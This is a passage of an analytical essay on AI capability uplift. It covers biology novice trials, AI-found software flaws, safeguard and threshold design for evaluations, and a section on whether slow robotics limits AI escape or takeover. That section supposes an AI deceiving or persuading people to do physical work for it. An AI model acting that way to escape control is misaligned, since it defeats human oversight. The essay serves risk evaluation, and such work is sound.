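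With the Spanish robot Agribot, a person found the fruit and a machine picked it, so the operator's wages used up much of the saving. Wages matter much less to an attacker willing to do the work personally. A grower also needs a robot to succeed with nearly every fruit, thousands of times a day, while an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once. The standards of speed, cost and reliability that have kept robots out of orchards therefore offer little protection against misuse.

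AI helps novices far more with tasks done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did most of the written problems, but even the low end of its 95% range, 2.63 times, is well above Hong and colleagues' best estimate of 1.4 for laboratory tasks. Both studies used models from the first half of 2025, so the difference more likely comes from the tasks and participants than from better AI.

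In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them. The novices discarded good answers or failed to ask for them, so a trial of assisted novices can underestimate what a more skilled user would get from the same model.

Specialists disagree about what untrained people lack. A small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), is based on the view that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite an extremist who carried out complex chemical work. One case shows that this can happen but not how often. The nine people who finished Hong and colleagues' core tasks are better evidence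 of how often it does.

The trial also suggests that people misjudge which steps of laboratory work are hard. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group succeeded. The other two core tasks were harder than expected. An evaluator who relied on experts' sense of difficulty would have looked for uplift in the wrong tasks.

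### Software flaws, where a machine can check the answer

Computer security lacks most of the obstacles that slow laboratory work and harvesting. An AI looking for a flaw in a program can run the program and find out at once whether its idea worked. It can repeat this many times at little expense, without waiting for a crop or damaging fruit. As with mathematical proofs, the computer provides the fast, accurate feedback that Narayanan thinks AI reasoning needs.

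Progress has been fast. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. According to the news site Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft also attributes the volume to language models.

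These numbers measure how many flaws people find and report, which mostly helps defenders. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds, attackers are using about twice as many flaws as a year earlier, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 and 1.4% of the 2025 total is less than 700.

Fixing software flaws has become slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 on VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws that Anthropic had found with AI. Of about 5,080 flaws, 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported the rest to the software's maintainers. The delay helps attackers, who can use a flaw until it is fixed.

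Whether a computer can quickly check each attempt at a task was a better guide to these advances than the progress of harvesting robots or how hard people find the task. A forecaster who relied only on either of those would have missed them. Few people can find a serious flaw in widely used software, for example, so that skill seems like one machines would learn late.

### Slow robots and AI that acts without people

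Some of the most serious scenarios that safety researchers consider involve an AI system escaping human control and pursuing its own aims. Slow progress in robotics is a reason to think this is some way off. Computers need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people keep all of these supplied. Robots that still fail at most household tasks could not take over that work. An AI that killed the people who maintain its hardware would probably lose that hardware soon afterwards.

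AI systems also have trouble with the planning such independence would require. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI "scientists" on 52 tasks based on the records of real laboratories. For each experiment the AI chooses, software returns the result the laboratory recorded or calculates one from its data, so no robot is needed. The strongest model scored an average of 45 out of 100.

The argument from robotics is sound for scenarios in which AI has to replace people completely, but much weaker if the AI can use people instead. A system that can pay, persuade or deceive someone into doing the physical work does not need a robot hand, and neither does one that advises a willing novice. The difficulty of robotics offers no protection against harm that takes place entirely on computers.

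Robots can also be useful to an AI without being good at picking fruit. They do well where people arrange the surroundings for them, which is much easier in a laboratory or a warehouse than in an orchard. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes laboratories in which robots already run experiments planned by software. These laboratories are narrow in scope, though, and adding a language model doesn't remove the engineering work of building and maintaining them. In January 2026 the team behind A-Lab, one of the best-known, corrected its earlier claims about how new its materials were and how well its experiments had worked.

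In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan calls it "false comfort" to argue that the safety risks of robotics can wait because robotics is a hard problem and won't improve overnight. His example is the sudden advance in computer vision around 2012, which nobody could have predicted from the slow years before it.

The harvesting record supports only half of Narayanan's warning. Computer vision improved suddenly, but picking robots did not, because vision was only one of the things holding them back. A sudden advance in robot learning could leave similar gaps in hands, sensors and batteries. Manufacturers would then have to build and install the machines. He stresses that new technology spreads slowly, and mentions that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Robots that could keep an industrial economy running would probably arrive years after a breakthrough in robotics.

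Those years would be useful only if people noticed the breakthrough and acted on it. Slow progress in robotics makes it reasonable to give less weight to the most extreme scenarios in the next few years. But it would be a mistake to treat it as a safeguard, since no one controls it or has been good at predicting when it will end.

### What evaluators can do instead of guessing

AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, mostly with questions and short exercises. Epoch AI argues that outsiders know very little about the quality of most of these tests because companies publish so little about them. It adds that the tests arguably leave out important physical obstacles, which are the main reason sceptics doubt that AI could help anyone make a biological weapon. Question-and-answer tests could help to rule out danger only while models scored below experts, and models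 now score above them.

Trials of whole tasks can fill part of the gap. They are like counting all the fruit on the tree instead of only the fruit the robot tried to pick. In a post on the organisers' lessons from the laboratory trial, METR (2026) puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two leading biology question sets, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Finding people who could run the trial was harder than paying for it, since it took four people more than a year.

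Evaluators need to measure progress on each step of a task as well as success on the whole. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the final success rate was too low to show much, but the step-by-step records showed that AI users were getting further. Such records also show where people get stuck, which determines how much an adviser can help. Because novices used the AI poorly, evaluators also need to test skilled users and the AI working alone. METR notes in its post that trials of expert teams will be much harder to design, partly because success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

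Repetition matters because the models change quickly. AI companies released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, so METR's post proposes running large trials separately, about twice a year, and using them to check the quicker tests run on each new model. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial.

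After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median forecast that, in a repeat, 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. In a group of 77, that is about five people versus eight or nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. A trial of the same size could show that these forecasts were much too low, but would be too small to distinguish 7% from 11%. Repeats therefore need more participants, or core tasks that more beginners can finish.

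Evaluators can also decide before a trial what result would change their policy. Parry and colleagues did something similar by asking forecasters how hypothetical trial results would change their risk estimates. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. At a 50% success rate, it would be 1.3%. These estimates are speculative, but writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. After the actual trial result came out, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

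The wording of a threshold also matters. If a company treats "no statistically significant uplift" as a pass, the easiest way to pass is to run a small trial. A safer rule would require the trial to rule out an uplift of a stated size. Hong and colleagues' trial could rule out a fivefold increase in success at the core tasks but not a doubling. Thresholds may also need correcting for practical reasons. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for one task after the trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, so the change could not favour either result.

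A threshold is of little use if the response takes months to build. METR points out that the filters that block dangerous questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows the need. Using filters early also gives companies time to reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions the filters refuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk of an epidemic. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also prevented users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

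Testing after release works only if the company can still change the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can tighten the filters when a trial finds a problem. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so a trial would have to come before publication.
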